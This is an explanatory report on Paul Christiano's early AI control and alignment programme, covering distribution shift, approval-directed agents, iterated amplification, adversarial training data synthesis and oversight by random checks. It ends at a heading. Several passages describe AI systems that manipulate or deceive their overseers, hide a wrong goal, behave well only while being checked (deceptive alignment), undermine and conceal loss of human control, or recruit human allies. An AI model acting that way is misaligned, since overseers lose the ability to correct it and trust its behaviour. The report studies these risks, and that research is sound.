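# Paul Christiano's AI control agenda and the role of adversarial training data synthesis

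## What Christiano meant by AI control

The researcher Paul Christiano used the phrase "AI control" from about 2014 for the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. He later called this problem "alignment". He set out a programme for solving it with ordinary machine learning, at first on a blog and later at the company OpenAI and the non-profit Alignment Research Center. As one part of the programme, he proposed adversarial data synthesis to prepare a system for situations it has not met in training. This means generating plausible examples of such situations, favouring those in which the current system would behave badly, and training the system on them before they occur.

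### Training, testing and distribution shift

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers, usually in many small steps, until the model's outputs score well by some measure.

In supervised learning, the measure comes from labelled examples, which are pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct output. Christiano gave the example of a car in the undated post *Scalable AI control*. An expert drives while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions. Training produces a model that predicts the expert's action from the readings, and the car takes the predicted action.

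In reinforcement learning, the system acts and from time to time receives a number called a reward, instead of being given correct answers to copy. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Christiano's early essay *The steering problem* defines the goal as maximising the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the simplest version, the user asks for something, the system attempts it, and the user presses a button if the result is good.

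A model could score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them, so developers keep some examples out of training and use them as test data. If the training and test data come from the same source, the error rate on the test data is a fair estimate of the error rate on further examples from that source, but not on examples from other sources. For instance, if every recording of the expert driver comes from dry summer roads, the model may do very well on the test recordings and still steer badly on ice.

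Researchers call this difference between the situations a system trained on and those it encounters in use a distribution shift. Let p be the frequencies of situations in the training data and q their frequencies in use. The test estimates the average error under p, but the operator is affected by the average error under q. If p contains almost no ice, errors on icy roads hardly affect the test result, but they can dominate the average error in use if the car is sold in Norway. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, included distribution shift among five practical research problems concerning accidents.

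### Christiano and the blog

Christiano began the blog as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He published it on the publishing site Medium under the name "AI Control", and Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, carried a copy. His index page there, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 posts and describes them as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". The list includes "Synthesizing training data" and "Handling adversarial errors".

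The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded part of the work with a $50,000 grant. In the project summary, which the institute later put online as *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), Christiano proposed a middle course between involving a person in every decision and letting a system pursue a goal without oversight. The system would be guided by what its operator would have done if involved. He named two difficulties. The system might do harm by predicting the operator wrongly, and operators would have to judge matters too complex for them to reason about unaided. Distribution shift belongs to the first difficulty because a model that predicts an operator's judgment, like any other model, can go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

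Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, according to Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in 2021. From 2017 to 2021 he led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's judgments of its outputs. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since succeeded by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

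In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to the foundation's announcement, *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*, he remains a senior technical adviser at the government centre, where he recuses himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In a November podcast interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) introduced him as also heading the Alignment Research Center. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that he described in the lectures how a capable AI system might recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another.

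### The problem as he posed it

In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano informally described the aim as getting AI systems to do what people want, as well as they can. AI systems might be very good at pursuing some objectives but much worse at serving human values, and he more precisely defined AI control as the work of making that difference small.

He expected a gap to open wherever the best available methods can only optimise what developers can measure or write down. *The steering problem* gives the example of an AI that must run an academic conference. Nobody can fully specify what makes a conference good. An AI that copies successful organisers can never do better than them. An AI that maximises people's satisfaction will deliver whatever the evaluation measures, and an evaluation thorough enough to prevent this would make the conference much more expensive.

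The definition depends on what a system is trying to do. In the interview with Filan, Christiano used the term "intent alignment" for the property that an AI is trying to do what its users want. An assistant that books the wrong hotel because it misread a message has made an honest mistake, and a more capable assistant would make fewer of them. But if an assistant has the wrong aim, greater capability lets it pursue that aim more effectively, which is why Christiano treated the two kinds of failure separately.

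Christiano also restricted himself to techniques that already existed. In his post *Research directions in AI control*, he planned to rely on supervised and reinforcement learning and to speculate as little as possible about future inventions. Another post, *A possible stance for AI control research*, gives the fullest defence of this choice. He argues there that researchers can run experiments on existing techniques, and that their work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, because if it arrives later, a larger and better-informed community would redo the work anyway.

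Christiano took two opposing arguments seriously. Powerful AI might be very different from present systems, and some theoretical work may have to be done one step at a time, which would make starting early very valuable. He replied to the second argument that even an extreme belief that the work is sequential would only cancel out the advantage of a larger future research community, and that later researchers would still have better tools and information.

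Critics objected that someone who had followed Christiano's advice decades earlier would have worked on controlling expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, and would have little to show for it today. Christiano replied that this research sounded worthwhile to him. He estimated that even a pessimist of that period should have given such techniques about a 10% chance of scaling far past human level, and he thought ten lost years of foundational theory would not have been hard to make up. He said he could not tell which of these judgments his critics rejected. His own bet has held up better than one on expert systems would have. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) still describes developers as using reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can.

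The last requirement, and for Christiano the distinctive one, was that a method be scalable, meaning that it should keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. The driving model and the reward button both fail this requirement, for different reasons.

- **The driving model.** A person needs some hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, and a model that copies people will reproduce the delay however good its learning algorithm becomes. Cars that copy human drivers would fall behind cars that pursue the goals of driving directly.
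- **The reward button.** A system that plans parties better than its user can judge them will produce plans that look good to the user. Since training favours whatever gets the button pressed, a sufficiently able system may also manipulate, deceive or threaten the person who holds it.

So the first method becomes uncompetitive and the second becomes unsafe. Christiano wanted to avoid both outcomes. In the slides for a January 2017 talk, also titled *Scalable AI control*, he proposed taking whatever AI system works best as a benchmark and building an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient. Both properties should hold as the underlying techniques improve. If the counterpart costs much more to build or run, developers have a reason to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems will gain influence. Christiano would have accepted a method that made new systems 1% harder to deploy, but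 not one that needed an unknown number of new insights for each generation of AI.

Keeping a person in charge of every decision does not meet the specification either. In *The steering problem*, Christiano imagined a million people overseeing a billion or a trillion machines, engineers approving individual Google searches, and a physics undergraduate supervising a team of world-class physicists. These overseers are too few, too slow or too poorly informed, and organisations that removed them would tend to outcompete those that kept them.

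In these early posts, Christiano guessed that the policy of doing nothing would turn out to scale, because people would learn to build AI that does what they want by the time they could build AI that does anything. He compared himself to an engineer at a car company who works on safety features for a future model. To do that work, the engineer has to imagine the car without the features rather than assume they will be there.

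His estimate of the danger has since risen. In the September 2026 statement he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and he stressed that these were subjective beliefs. Two months later he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%. He still worries about largely the same mechanism, that training for reward might lead agents to undermine human control and hide it, but he now thinks recent incidents have made this more than a theoretical possibility.

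### From "control" to "alignment"

In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, posted on 19 November 2016, Christiano (2016) ordered the three terms from broad to narrow. Safety covered every risk from AI. Control, the term he preferred at the time for his own subject, meant making sure that AI systems "don't competently pursue the wrong thing". Value alignment was the still narrower problem of building systems that share human preferences. The quotation appears in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Resolved: who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, where one participant traced "alignment" to a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote of "the value alignment problem".

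"Alignment" replaced "control" over the following months. The January 2017 slides use "AI control" in the title and "aligned analog" in the text. An essay that now has "alignment" in its title appears as "Prosaic AI control" in *My recent posts*, a roundup Christiano wrote for another forum. By 2018 he had renamed the blog "AI Alignment" and was using "alignment" roughly where the 2016 scheme had used "control". The two terms are not exactly equivalent, because locking an AI inside a secure computer might control it without changing what it is trying to do, and Christiano's "alignment" excludes such measures. Since 2023 "AI control" has mostly meant measures of that kind, which limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned, but this report uses the phrase in Christiano's older sense.

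### A system that passes its tests

A system trained to behave as its operators want in every situation in its training data can still fail under distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues described an example from speech recognition, which some of them had seen in systems they had trained themselves. A recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy speech, and it often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. Testing it on more clean recordings would not reveal the problem. An operator who planned to step in whenever the system was unsure would seldom have a reason to, because of its high confidence.

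A bad transcript does little harm, and developers can correct it, add it to the training data and train again. Correcting mistakes afterwards is too late for a system with the authority to move money or run machinery if its first mistake in an unfamiliar situation is irreversible. Speech engineers can also mix recorded noise into clean speech before training, so that the recogniser has already been trained on noise when a customer calls from a railway station. They can do this because they know to expect noise and can produce it easily. For a system that makes decisions in an open-ended world, developers would first have to work out which unfamiliar situations it will face, and then produce examples realistic enough to train on.

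## The parts of the programme and how they depend on one another

### Agents that act on predicted approval

How much harm a system does in an unfamiliar situation depends partly on how it chooses its actions. In the early post *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed an agent that estimates how a human overseer, whom he called Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

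An approval-directed agent in situation s picks the action a that maximises E[R(s, a)], where R is Hugh's rating and E is the average over everything the agent is unsure of. A goal-directed agent instead maximises E[U(w)], where w is the resulting state of the world, perhaps years later, and U scores it. In chess, the goal-directed agent plays the move most likely to win, while the approval-directed agent plays the move Hugh would rate highest, even if he would overlook a better one. With approval-direction, an action has to look good to both the agent and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

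Hugh still gains from this arrangement because he seldom has to rate anything. The agent can predict what he would say if he had several hours, powerful computers and many assistants for each decision, which is more than any real overseer could have. Hugh can also oversee a large number of agents at once.

The agent's behaviour also depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent drives. Christiano's remedy was to make the ratings reflect what is at stake. If Hugh gives, for example, 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for waiting and 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the agent waits, because driving still has an expected rating of only 0.99.

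Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with systems that imitate their users and systems that learn their users' narrow preferences about the task at hand. He called them all act-based agents because they work from the user's short-term preferences about what to do next. He expected them to tolerate mistakes well. If the user rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly and somebody notices, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal has a reason to hide the error. He added that even a very crude model of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of an action that kills them.

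Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of Christiano's approach, objected that the model might generalise strangely. It might learn that people approve of whatever maximises some expected utility, get the utility slightly wrong, and kill its users because doing so scored highly on the wrong utility. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of human judgment, and that the real disagreement was over how hard it would be for a system to notice this. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, raised a problem that this reply does not resolve. An agent that searches for the action with the highest predicted rating will tend to find actions whose ratings it overestimates, whereas one that draws its actions from the usual range of human behaviour will mostly stay among sensible ones.

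Christiano had similarly conceded in the original post that agents which maximise reported approval in test cases may not do so in general, just as humans do not reliably maximise their reproductive fitness. Developers of an act-based agent do not have to write down a long-term goal, but the agent is still vulnerable to distribution shift.

### From four research directions to three areas

Christiano's first list of priorities assumed agents of this kind. In *Research directions in AI control*, he explained that he preferred them mainly because researchers could start on them with existing techniques. He then named four directions:

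- finding out how far imitation of human behaviour can serve as a scalable method;
- making efficient use of human feedback, which he expected to be scarce;
- explaining human judgments and disagreements, because overseers would have to understand the plans and beliefs of AI systems and nobody could yet do the same for people;
- designing feedback for reinforcement learning where the real objective is implicit and hard to optimise.

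This list had no separate heading for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. When Christiano divided the work into three areas in February 2017, he put "reliability and robustness" first. It covered failures under distribution shift and failures on a small part of the training distribution itself.

"Oversight and reward learning" concerns the objective, which Christiano thought developers would have to learn from people's feedback and demonstrations. "Deliberation and amplification" covers tasks for which human judgment is too weak a standard. For instance, nobody knew how to train a system to plan cities better than people can without spending billions of dollars trying out its ideas.

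Christiano thought researchers understood the robustness problem fairly well but neglected it, and that it looked really hard. Work on reward learning was growing quickly, and almost nobody was working on amplification. He later used a coarser division into oversight and avoiding catastrophes, which Daniel Ziegler explains in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022).

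Data synthesis is part of the work on reliability and robustness. It does not help a system whose objective is wrong, because the system would only learn that objective more thoroughly from more examples.

### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano also set out three properties that he wanted from any solution, and he admitted that they were very demanding.

Christiano calls a method secure if it works even when nature behaves like an adversary. Since no system can perform well on every input, he meant that it should never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while they keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. People often discover that software works well enough by trying it, but such evidence tends to fail once someone attacks the software. A secure method would therefore need a supporting argument as well as a record of good results.

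A method is competitive if it meets the standard in the January 2017 slides, which is to produce an aligned system nearly as efficient as the best unaligned one. Christiano remarked that avoiding unsafe AI is easy, because one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that the question is how much one has to give up. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources that alignment consumes falls towards zero as systems become more powerful.

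One reason for this standard was intellectual honesty. Researchers can easily tell that a method forbids some useful technique, but hardly how great a disadvantage that will eventually be, so a lower standard would make wishful thinking easier. The other reason was political. Without competitive methods, only regulation and international agreement could stop developers from skimping on alignment.

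Christiano had demanded scalability from the start, and he now argued that this probably rules out hand-written reward functions. An imperfect function that works for a weak system is likely to go wrong with a strong one.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a regular newsletter on the field, found the three areas convincing but doubted the desiderata, which seemed very difficult to satisfy and not strictly necessary for a good outcome. Christiano's essay partly addresses the difficulty by arguing that, if the requirements prove impossible, researchers should first establish clearly why, because this would help them choose better targets and prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution.

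Shah doubted that anyone would ever find this out. Researchers might work on robustness for years without building a system they know to be secure or discovering a fundamental obstacle, while the systems developers actually train turn out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Most of the work would then be wasted. Shah traced the disagreement to pessimism about how much conceptual thinking can achieve, but was less confident in this view because such thinking has been very important in a few cases.

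The choice of standard affects what one can expect from data synthesis. If Shah is right, a program that generates most of the dangerous situations a system will meet would be very valuable, but making the system secure in Christiano's sense would also require an argument that the remaining situations are harmless.

### Iterated amplification and distillation

Christiano's main proposal for combining the three areas is iterated amplification. It starts with a person, H, and a weak but aligned AI system, A, and repeats two operations.

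1. **Amplification:** H works on a hard question with A as an assistant. H might take an hour and consult A thousands of times. Christiano wrote the combination as Hᴬ. It is slow and expensive, but it should reach better decisions than A does alone.
2. **Distillation:** Developers train a new system, A⁺, to do quickly what Hᴬ does slowly. A⁺ may learn by copying the answers of Hᴬ, or Hᴬ may rate the answers of A⁺ and so provide a reward.

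H then works with A⁺ in place of A, and the pair forms a more capable overseer for the next round.

Suppose a city asks whether to replace its busiest bus route with a tram. A can look up figures and do arithmetic, but it can't answer the whole question. H splits it into three smaller questions: how many journeys do people make on the bus each day, how many would they make on the tram, and what would each extra journey cost? A finds from the ticket records that people make 8,000 journeys a day on the bus.

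The tram figure is still too hard, so H splits that question again. A reports that 60,000 people live near the planned stops, and that people in similar districts elsewhere each make 0.2 tram journeys a day. This gives 12,000 journeys a day, or 4,000 more than the bus. If the tram costs €10 million a year more to run and pay off, each extra journey costs about €7. H asks A what each extra journey would cost if it came from adding buses instead. A answers €3, so H advises against the tram.

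The question and the final answer become one training example for A⁺. After enough such examples, A⁺ should be able to answer questions like this directly. H can then treat the value of a single tram line as one part of a larger question, such as how to plan the city's transport for the next twenty years.

OpenAI described the same process as building up a training signal from small tasks. People help solve slightly larger tasks by breaking them into pieces that the current system can handle, and the solutions are used to train a system that handles the larger tasks without human help. If the process works, it eventually produces an automated system for tasks that never had a direct training signal.

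In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano compared the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that had recently learned Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero has a fast function that suggests moves, and before each move it runs 1,600 steps of search guided by that function. Training teaches the function to predict what the search will choose. A better function makes the search better, which gives the function a better target.

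In the comments, readers pointed out a weakness in the comparison with Go. Every simulated game ends with a winner, even if both sides play badly, so the program has a factual result to base its judgments on. A discussion between a person and copies of an assistant produces no such result.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested iterated amplification on simple algorithmic problems. The method matched ordinary supervised learning trained on the correct answers, and needed only slightly more training steps. In a newsletter entry, Shah called the paper the best explanation of how iterated amplification works, but noted that it covers one method of training with a better-informed overseer and leaves out much of Christiano's thinking. In particular, the experiments provide little evidence about how to keep distillation safe.

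Christiano argued by induction that the whole process would be safe. If Hᴬ is aligned and distillation preserves alignment, then A⁺ is aligned. If A⁺ is aligned and amplification preserves alignment, then H working with A⁺ is aligned, and so on for every later round. He had not formalised the argument, and he warned that a small probability of failure might grow exponentially as the rounds continue.

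Christiano also estimated how much computation the process might add. The overhead is f + c × k, where f is the fraction by which reward learning and robustness measures slow down training, c is the number of calls to the overseer for each call to the agent, and k is the computation an overseer call takes relative to an agent call. He said he would be happy with 10% + 0.01% × 1,000, or 20%. Training N separate agents could multiply the total by N, but if each agent takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier agents together add only 25% to the training time of the last one.

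The extra computation for adversarial training counts toward the fraction f. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that f would shrink as learning algorithms improve. One reason was that adversarial training might also make the system better at its ordinary work.

### What reliability and security amplification can repair

If each call to A has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and one bad answer spoils the result, a computation that makes ten calls will fail about 10% of the time. After several rounds of amplification, failure could be almost certain. Christiano proposed two further operations to counteract this.

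Reliability amplification deals with failures that happen by chance. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The problem is to combine many copies of such a person or AI system into a group that would want this on only one day in a billion.

In his scheme, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. Suppose each copy is adversarial with probability ε. The probability that at least two are adversarial is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%, and the scheme does not try to handle these cases. Exactly one is adversarial about 3% of the time. If the system picked at random among all three proposals, it would get a bad result in a third of those cases,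 or 1% overall, which is no better than using a single copy. The scheme helps only to the extent that the two sound copies can recognise good proposals.

If they always can, voting may more than make up for the harm that amplification does. If ε is 1%, voting reduces the failure rate to 0.03%, and a computation that makes ten such decisions fails about 0.3% of the time, which is still better than the original 1%. But if ε is 5%, voting reduces the rate only to 0.7%, and ten decisions raise it to 7%, which is worse than the original 5%. So the method needs a system that is already fairly reliable.

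Christiano pointed out other limits. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the sound copies cannot agree on which good answer to back, voting cannot reduce the chance of choosing the bad one below 1%. An adversarial copy that is much cleverer than the others may persuade them to back its answer. And copies that spend time criticising one another's proposals have less time to think about the problem, so making the system more reliable also makes it somewhat less capable.

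The calculation also assumes that failures do not depend on the question. A reader of Christiano's post observed that voting makes matters worse on a question the agent is very likely to fail. If each copy fails on it 60% of the time, a majority of three will fail about 65% of the time. Three copies of one trained model share everything they learned, including any mistaken response to a rare kind of input.

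Models with different origins may share fewer faults. A later talk, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, presents a method that draws an answer from the overlap between several models and abstains when there is no overlap. Its guarantees hold only if more than half of the models are safe.

Security amplification deals with inputs that reliably cause failure. Christiano preferred to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than by how common such inputs are, because an input that is exponentially hard to find will not turn up in practice. The bad inputs he had in mind were threats, tricks and unreasonably persuasive arguments that would mislead a human judge, and therefore any system that learned to imitate that judge.

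His candidate solution, which he called meta-execution, splits an input among many copies of the agent so that almost none of them sees the whole. Suppose an agent fails badly whenever it reads a certain phrase. Under meta-execution, one copy handles each word, and other copies work with abstract descriptions such as "the sentence with this list of words". An attacker can no longer just send the phrase, and has to get the system to produce it internally. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

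Even perfect security amplification would be only a partial fix. Christiano stated that, when followed by distillation, it removes only the vulnerabilities that came from the human and leaves those that the learning process introduces.

### Where generated cases enter

Those remaining vulnerabilities arise at distillation, so the programme uses generated training cases at this step. Training makes A⁺ agree with Hᴬ on the questions that developers collected. If one question in ten million is of a certain unusual kind, A⁺ could get all of these wrong with no visible effect on its average error, even if Hᴬ answers every one correctly.

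In the tram example, the training questions might all come from ordinary planning files. If someone later submits a file with a forged passenger count, H would discover the forgery by splitting the question up and having A check the ticket records. A⁺ answers in one step and may have learned to rely on the count in the file, because that count was always right in training. To prevent this, a person or a program can write files with forged counts in advance, have Hᴬ answer questions about them, and add the results to the training data. The adversarial version of this method looks for forgeries that A⁺ currently accepts.

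Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes distillation as a combination of several methods. Imitation gets the new agent started. Reinforcement learning, with the amplified system helping to specify the reward, contributes most to aligning it. Robustness techniques supplement these methods, including red teams that invent scenarios in which the agent could gain by subverting its overseer. Zhu called it a common misconception that the agenda just alternates imitation and amplification, since this leaves out the components meant to ensure alignment.

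Synthesis depends on several other parts of the programme. An invented situation never takes place, so it has no outcome for a goal-directed reward to score, but an overseer can still say which action would be acceptable in it. Synthetic data therefore suits act-based training. Amplification supplies an overseer strong enough to give a useful answer. According to Zhu, A⁺ should be more capable than A but much weaker than Hᴬ, so that Hᴬ should be able to recognise a subversive plan. The overseer also needs enough information to judge the agent's actions, which Christiano treated as a separate problem called informed oversight.

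In return, synthesis protects the induction that iterated amplification relies on. Once H uses A⁺ as an assistant, any fault in A⁺ becomes a fault in the next overseer, which supplies the training signal for the next agent. A fault that developers miss in one round can therefore spread to later ones.

Synthesis also addresses a distribution shift that the programme itself creates. With better assistants, H asks harder questions and splits them differently, so the questions A⁺ receives in use will differ somewhat from those in its training data. In *Synthesizing training data*, Christiano wrote that changes caused by introducing machine-learning systems are especially hard to handle with traditional methods, and are unavoidable in schemes that build each system with the help of the last. Training on synthetic versions of the expected situations is meant to let the new agent work without an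 overseer on call.

The parts depend on one another in a circle, because assistants from earlier distillation help to judge the cases meant to make distillation safe. Christiano noticed an extreme form of this circularity in a simplified version of the scheme, which trains a single agent and also uses it to define its own reward. The agent might manipulate its reward to favour further manipulation. He suggested that H should sometimes judge without the agent's help or consult an older version of it.

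### Doubts about the robustness step

Shah accepted robustness as one of the three central areas but did not see how an agent trained by iterated amplification would become robust, even if researchers completely solved all the problems they were then working on in adversarial training, interpretability and verification. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* similarly called safe distillation the hardest challenge of the approach, and the reply referred to the same three lines of research.

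In March 2017 Christiano gave the basic strategy perhaps a 50% chance of eventually working for state-of-the-art reinforcement learning systems that don't use a model of the world to plan ahead, and he named robustness as the largest technical uncertainty. In February 2018 he wrote that the difficulty of preventing rare catastrophic failures was among the most likely reasons that aligning ordinary machine learning might prove impossible. He remained hopeful because there were several complementary approaches and none had met a convincing deal-breaker. That is a reason to continue the research, but it is not the account Shah was asking for.

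The commenter who worried about distillation also thought the restrictions that make distillation safe would rule out the most capable systems. Assuming distillation by supervised learning alone, this reader gave only a 10% probability that an aligned system would take at most five times as long to develop as an unaligned one, and 60% that it would take at most a hundred times as long. These were one person's untested guesses, but they are very far from the 20% overhead in computation that Christiano hoped for.

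Data synthesis cannot solve some of the problems Christiano listed. In *Prize for probable problems*, he acknowledged that some important parts of human thinking might be too large to learn safely from a person, yet impossible to split into smaller pieces. Amplification might also work only with a much deeper theory of effective thinking, of the kind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was seeking. In either case, Hᴬ would be a poor overseer, and generating more situations for it to judge would train A⁺ to reproduce Hᴬ's mistakes.

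## Errors after training, and oversight by random checks

Before Christiano turned to invented situations, he tried to rely on real ones through a method he called counterfactual oversight. A person keeps judging a small random share of a system's decisions for as long as the system is in use, and the system keeps learning from those judgments. This handles many kinds of distribution shift, but only if people can survive the mistakes the system makes while it is still learning.

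### Bounds on the number of mistakes

In *Handling adversarial errors*, a post he last edited in February 2016, Christiano argued that developers can never realistically say that a model has finished learning, because any training data will lack some features of the world. Even so, learning theory can often bound the total number of mistakes the model makes.

*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) gives the standard definition of a mistake bound. A learner has mistake bound M if it makes at most M wrong predictions on any sequence of examples that one of its possible rules fits perfectly. Suppose a learner starts with 1,024 possible rules, one of which is always right. It predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict, then sees the correct answer and discards every rule that got it wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining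 rules, so after ten mistakes only the right one is left.

The bound holds for examples in any order, so it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. If all the rules agree about every example for three years, the learner makes no mistakes, but it also learns nothing about which rule is right. All ten mistakes might then come in one week. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains that an adversary who chooses each example in response to the learner's predictions can force even the best learner to make as many mistakes as its bound allows.

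Christiano called errors adversarial if they may occur at the worst possible moment. His post *Online guarantees and AI control* gives an example of how a predictor can make such errors and still get a good total score. The predictor only has to do as well overall as a human would. It is very good at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to people, and it earns a point each time it does so. Each point can offset getting one important prediction completely wrong. If it has earned 10,000 points and only 50 predictions matter, it can get all 50 wrong and still beat the human. Christiano thought this behaviour would be very unnatural. He suggested ruling it out by requiring the predictor to do as well as a team made up of itself and a human, who could take over the important predictions, but he found this fix unsatisfying.

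Christiano saw three ways to respond to adversarial errors. Researchers could give up supervised learning, understand it well enough to control its errors, or build systems that can tolerate a few errors whenever they occur. He preferred the last option because supervised learning was too effective to give up, and he was not sure that the statements researchers would need to prove about its errors were true.

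### Two stories about badly timed errors

Christiano told two stories in which errors really do come at the worst time. He warned that both were outlandish.

In the first, aliens breed humans to solve problems. They surround people with challenges, such as big game to hunt, and let them have one child for each challenge they solve. The humans become very good at this, but they also come to care about many other things. If they discover that the aliens use their answers in the outside world, they might deliberately give a bad answer that helps them escape. Developers similarly keep whichever models do well in training. A model may do well because it has the properties they wanted, or because it treats good performance as the best way to survive. A model of the second kind might change its behaviour once its survival no longer depends on its score. Researchers later called a version of this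 problem deceptive alignment.

In the other story, a learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses and raises the probability of those that predict well. One hypothesis is that the world is what it seems, and another is that it is a computer simulation that will end next Tuesday. Both make the same predictions until Tuesday, so no earlier evidence can favour one over the other. A learner that assigns the simulation a high probability may do something very strange on Monday.

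Christiano replied that the total amount of strange behaviour is still limited. When the world does not end on Tuesday, the learner rejects the hypothesis that it would. If the learner gave the truth an initial probability of 1 in 1,024 and always follows the majority view, it can make at most ten mistakes, again by the halving argument. A model with its own aims likewise loses ground to an honest competitor each time it misbehaves, as long as the search found an honest model and selection continues. If the search found none, or the learner is nearly certain that it lives in a simulation, the learning algorithm has failed to meet its guarantee. Christiano set such cases aside, though he said that designing good learning algorithms might be the hardest part of AI control.

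### One wrong belief about primes

Adversarial errors matter even if nothing so strange ever happens. Christiano thought that if a few badly placed errors can ruin a scheme, its training data may be missing something important. He gave one of his own earlier proposals as an example.

A person asks an AI whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To evaluate the answer, the person asks the same question about the numbers from 1 to 4,000 and from 4,001 to 8,000. If the three answers are consistent, the AI gets a good reward for the original answer. The process then picks one of the two halves at random and tests that answer the same way. After about 13 halvings, a single number remains. The AI says whether it is prime, and the person checks this by hand.

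If the AI never makes an error at any level, its answers about single numbers are right, so its answers about pairs are right, and so on up to 8,000. Now suppose the AI has one false belief, that 1 is prime.

| Range | True number of primes | Number if 1 counts as prime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,000 | 550 (even) | 551 (odd) |
| 4,001 to 8,000 | 457 (odd) | 457 (odd) |
| 1 to 8,000 | 1,007 (odd) | 1,008 (even) |

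The AI's answer, "even", is wrong, but it passes the check and earns a full reward because two odd numbers add up to an even one. The same thing happens at every lower level, because the range that contains 1 and the half that contains 1 are both off by one. Only the final check by hand can reveal the mistake, and only if the number it reaches is 1. If every number is equally likely to come up, the chance of missing the mistake is 7,999 in 8,000. After the person has asked the question a thousand times, there is still an 88% chance that no check has found the mistake.

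On average, the AI will give about 8,000 wrong answers before it is corrected. Yet a mistake bound may count them all as one error because, as Christiano pointed out, an output is an error for the learner only if it lowers the payoff. The random checks are spread evenly over the whole range, but the only fact that matters is in a small part of it. Christiano concluded that the scheme needed a way to direct attention to the data points most likely to be surprising.

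### How counterfactual oversight works

Christiano described the method in *Human in counterfactual loop* for systems that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or make war. Each decision goes through the following steps:

1. The system predicts how the overseer would judge the available actions.
2. It acts on that prediction without waiting.
3. A random process, which the system cannot predict, flips a biased coin. In Christiano's example it comes up heads 0.001% of the time.
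4. If the coin comes up heads, the overseer studies the decision and gives a judgment, which the system learns from. If it comes up tails, nobody looks at the decision.

The original post puts the coin flip before the decision, but *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* puts it after, which makes it clearer that the system cannot know the result when it acts. As with approval-directed agents, one person can oversee many machines and spend hours on a single judgment. A group can also act as the overseer, and Christiano suggested a "democracy-in-the-loop".

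The coin gives every decision in use the same chance of becoming a training example, so each kind of situation is, on average, as common in training as in use. To behave well only when someone is checking, the system would have to predict the coin flips. The checks also give a fair estimate of its performance. If the overseer judges 1,000 of 100,000 decisions and finds three bad ones, there are probably about 297 more among the other 99,000.

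Christiano thought this was more protection than most applications would need, and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for it. But counterfactual oversight changed his view of supervised learning. It largely removed his concern that human judgments could give a sophisticated AI only auxiliary information and could not be part of the definition of correct behaviour.

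The system's decision must also not influence the judgment that it later learns from. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post about the same idea, lists this as a separate requirement, and a commenter described how it might fail. Suppose two firms each have an AI that forecasts share prices, and each scores its AI only on randomly chosen days when it keeps the forecast secret. The other firm may still publish its forecast on those days. If both AIs predict a crash, traders who believe the published forecast may sell and cause one, and the secret forecast will score well. The two AIs could learn to make predictions that come true only because people believe them. The commenter suggested that the firms would have to use the same coin flips to choose the days.

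### The wait for a correction

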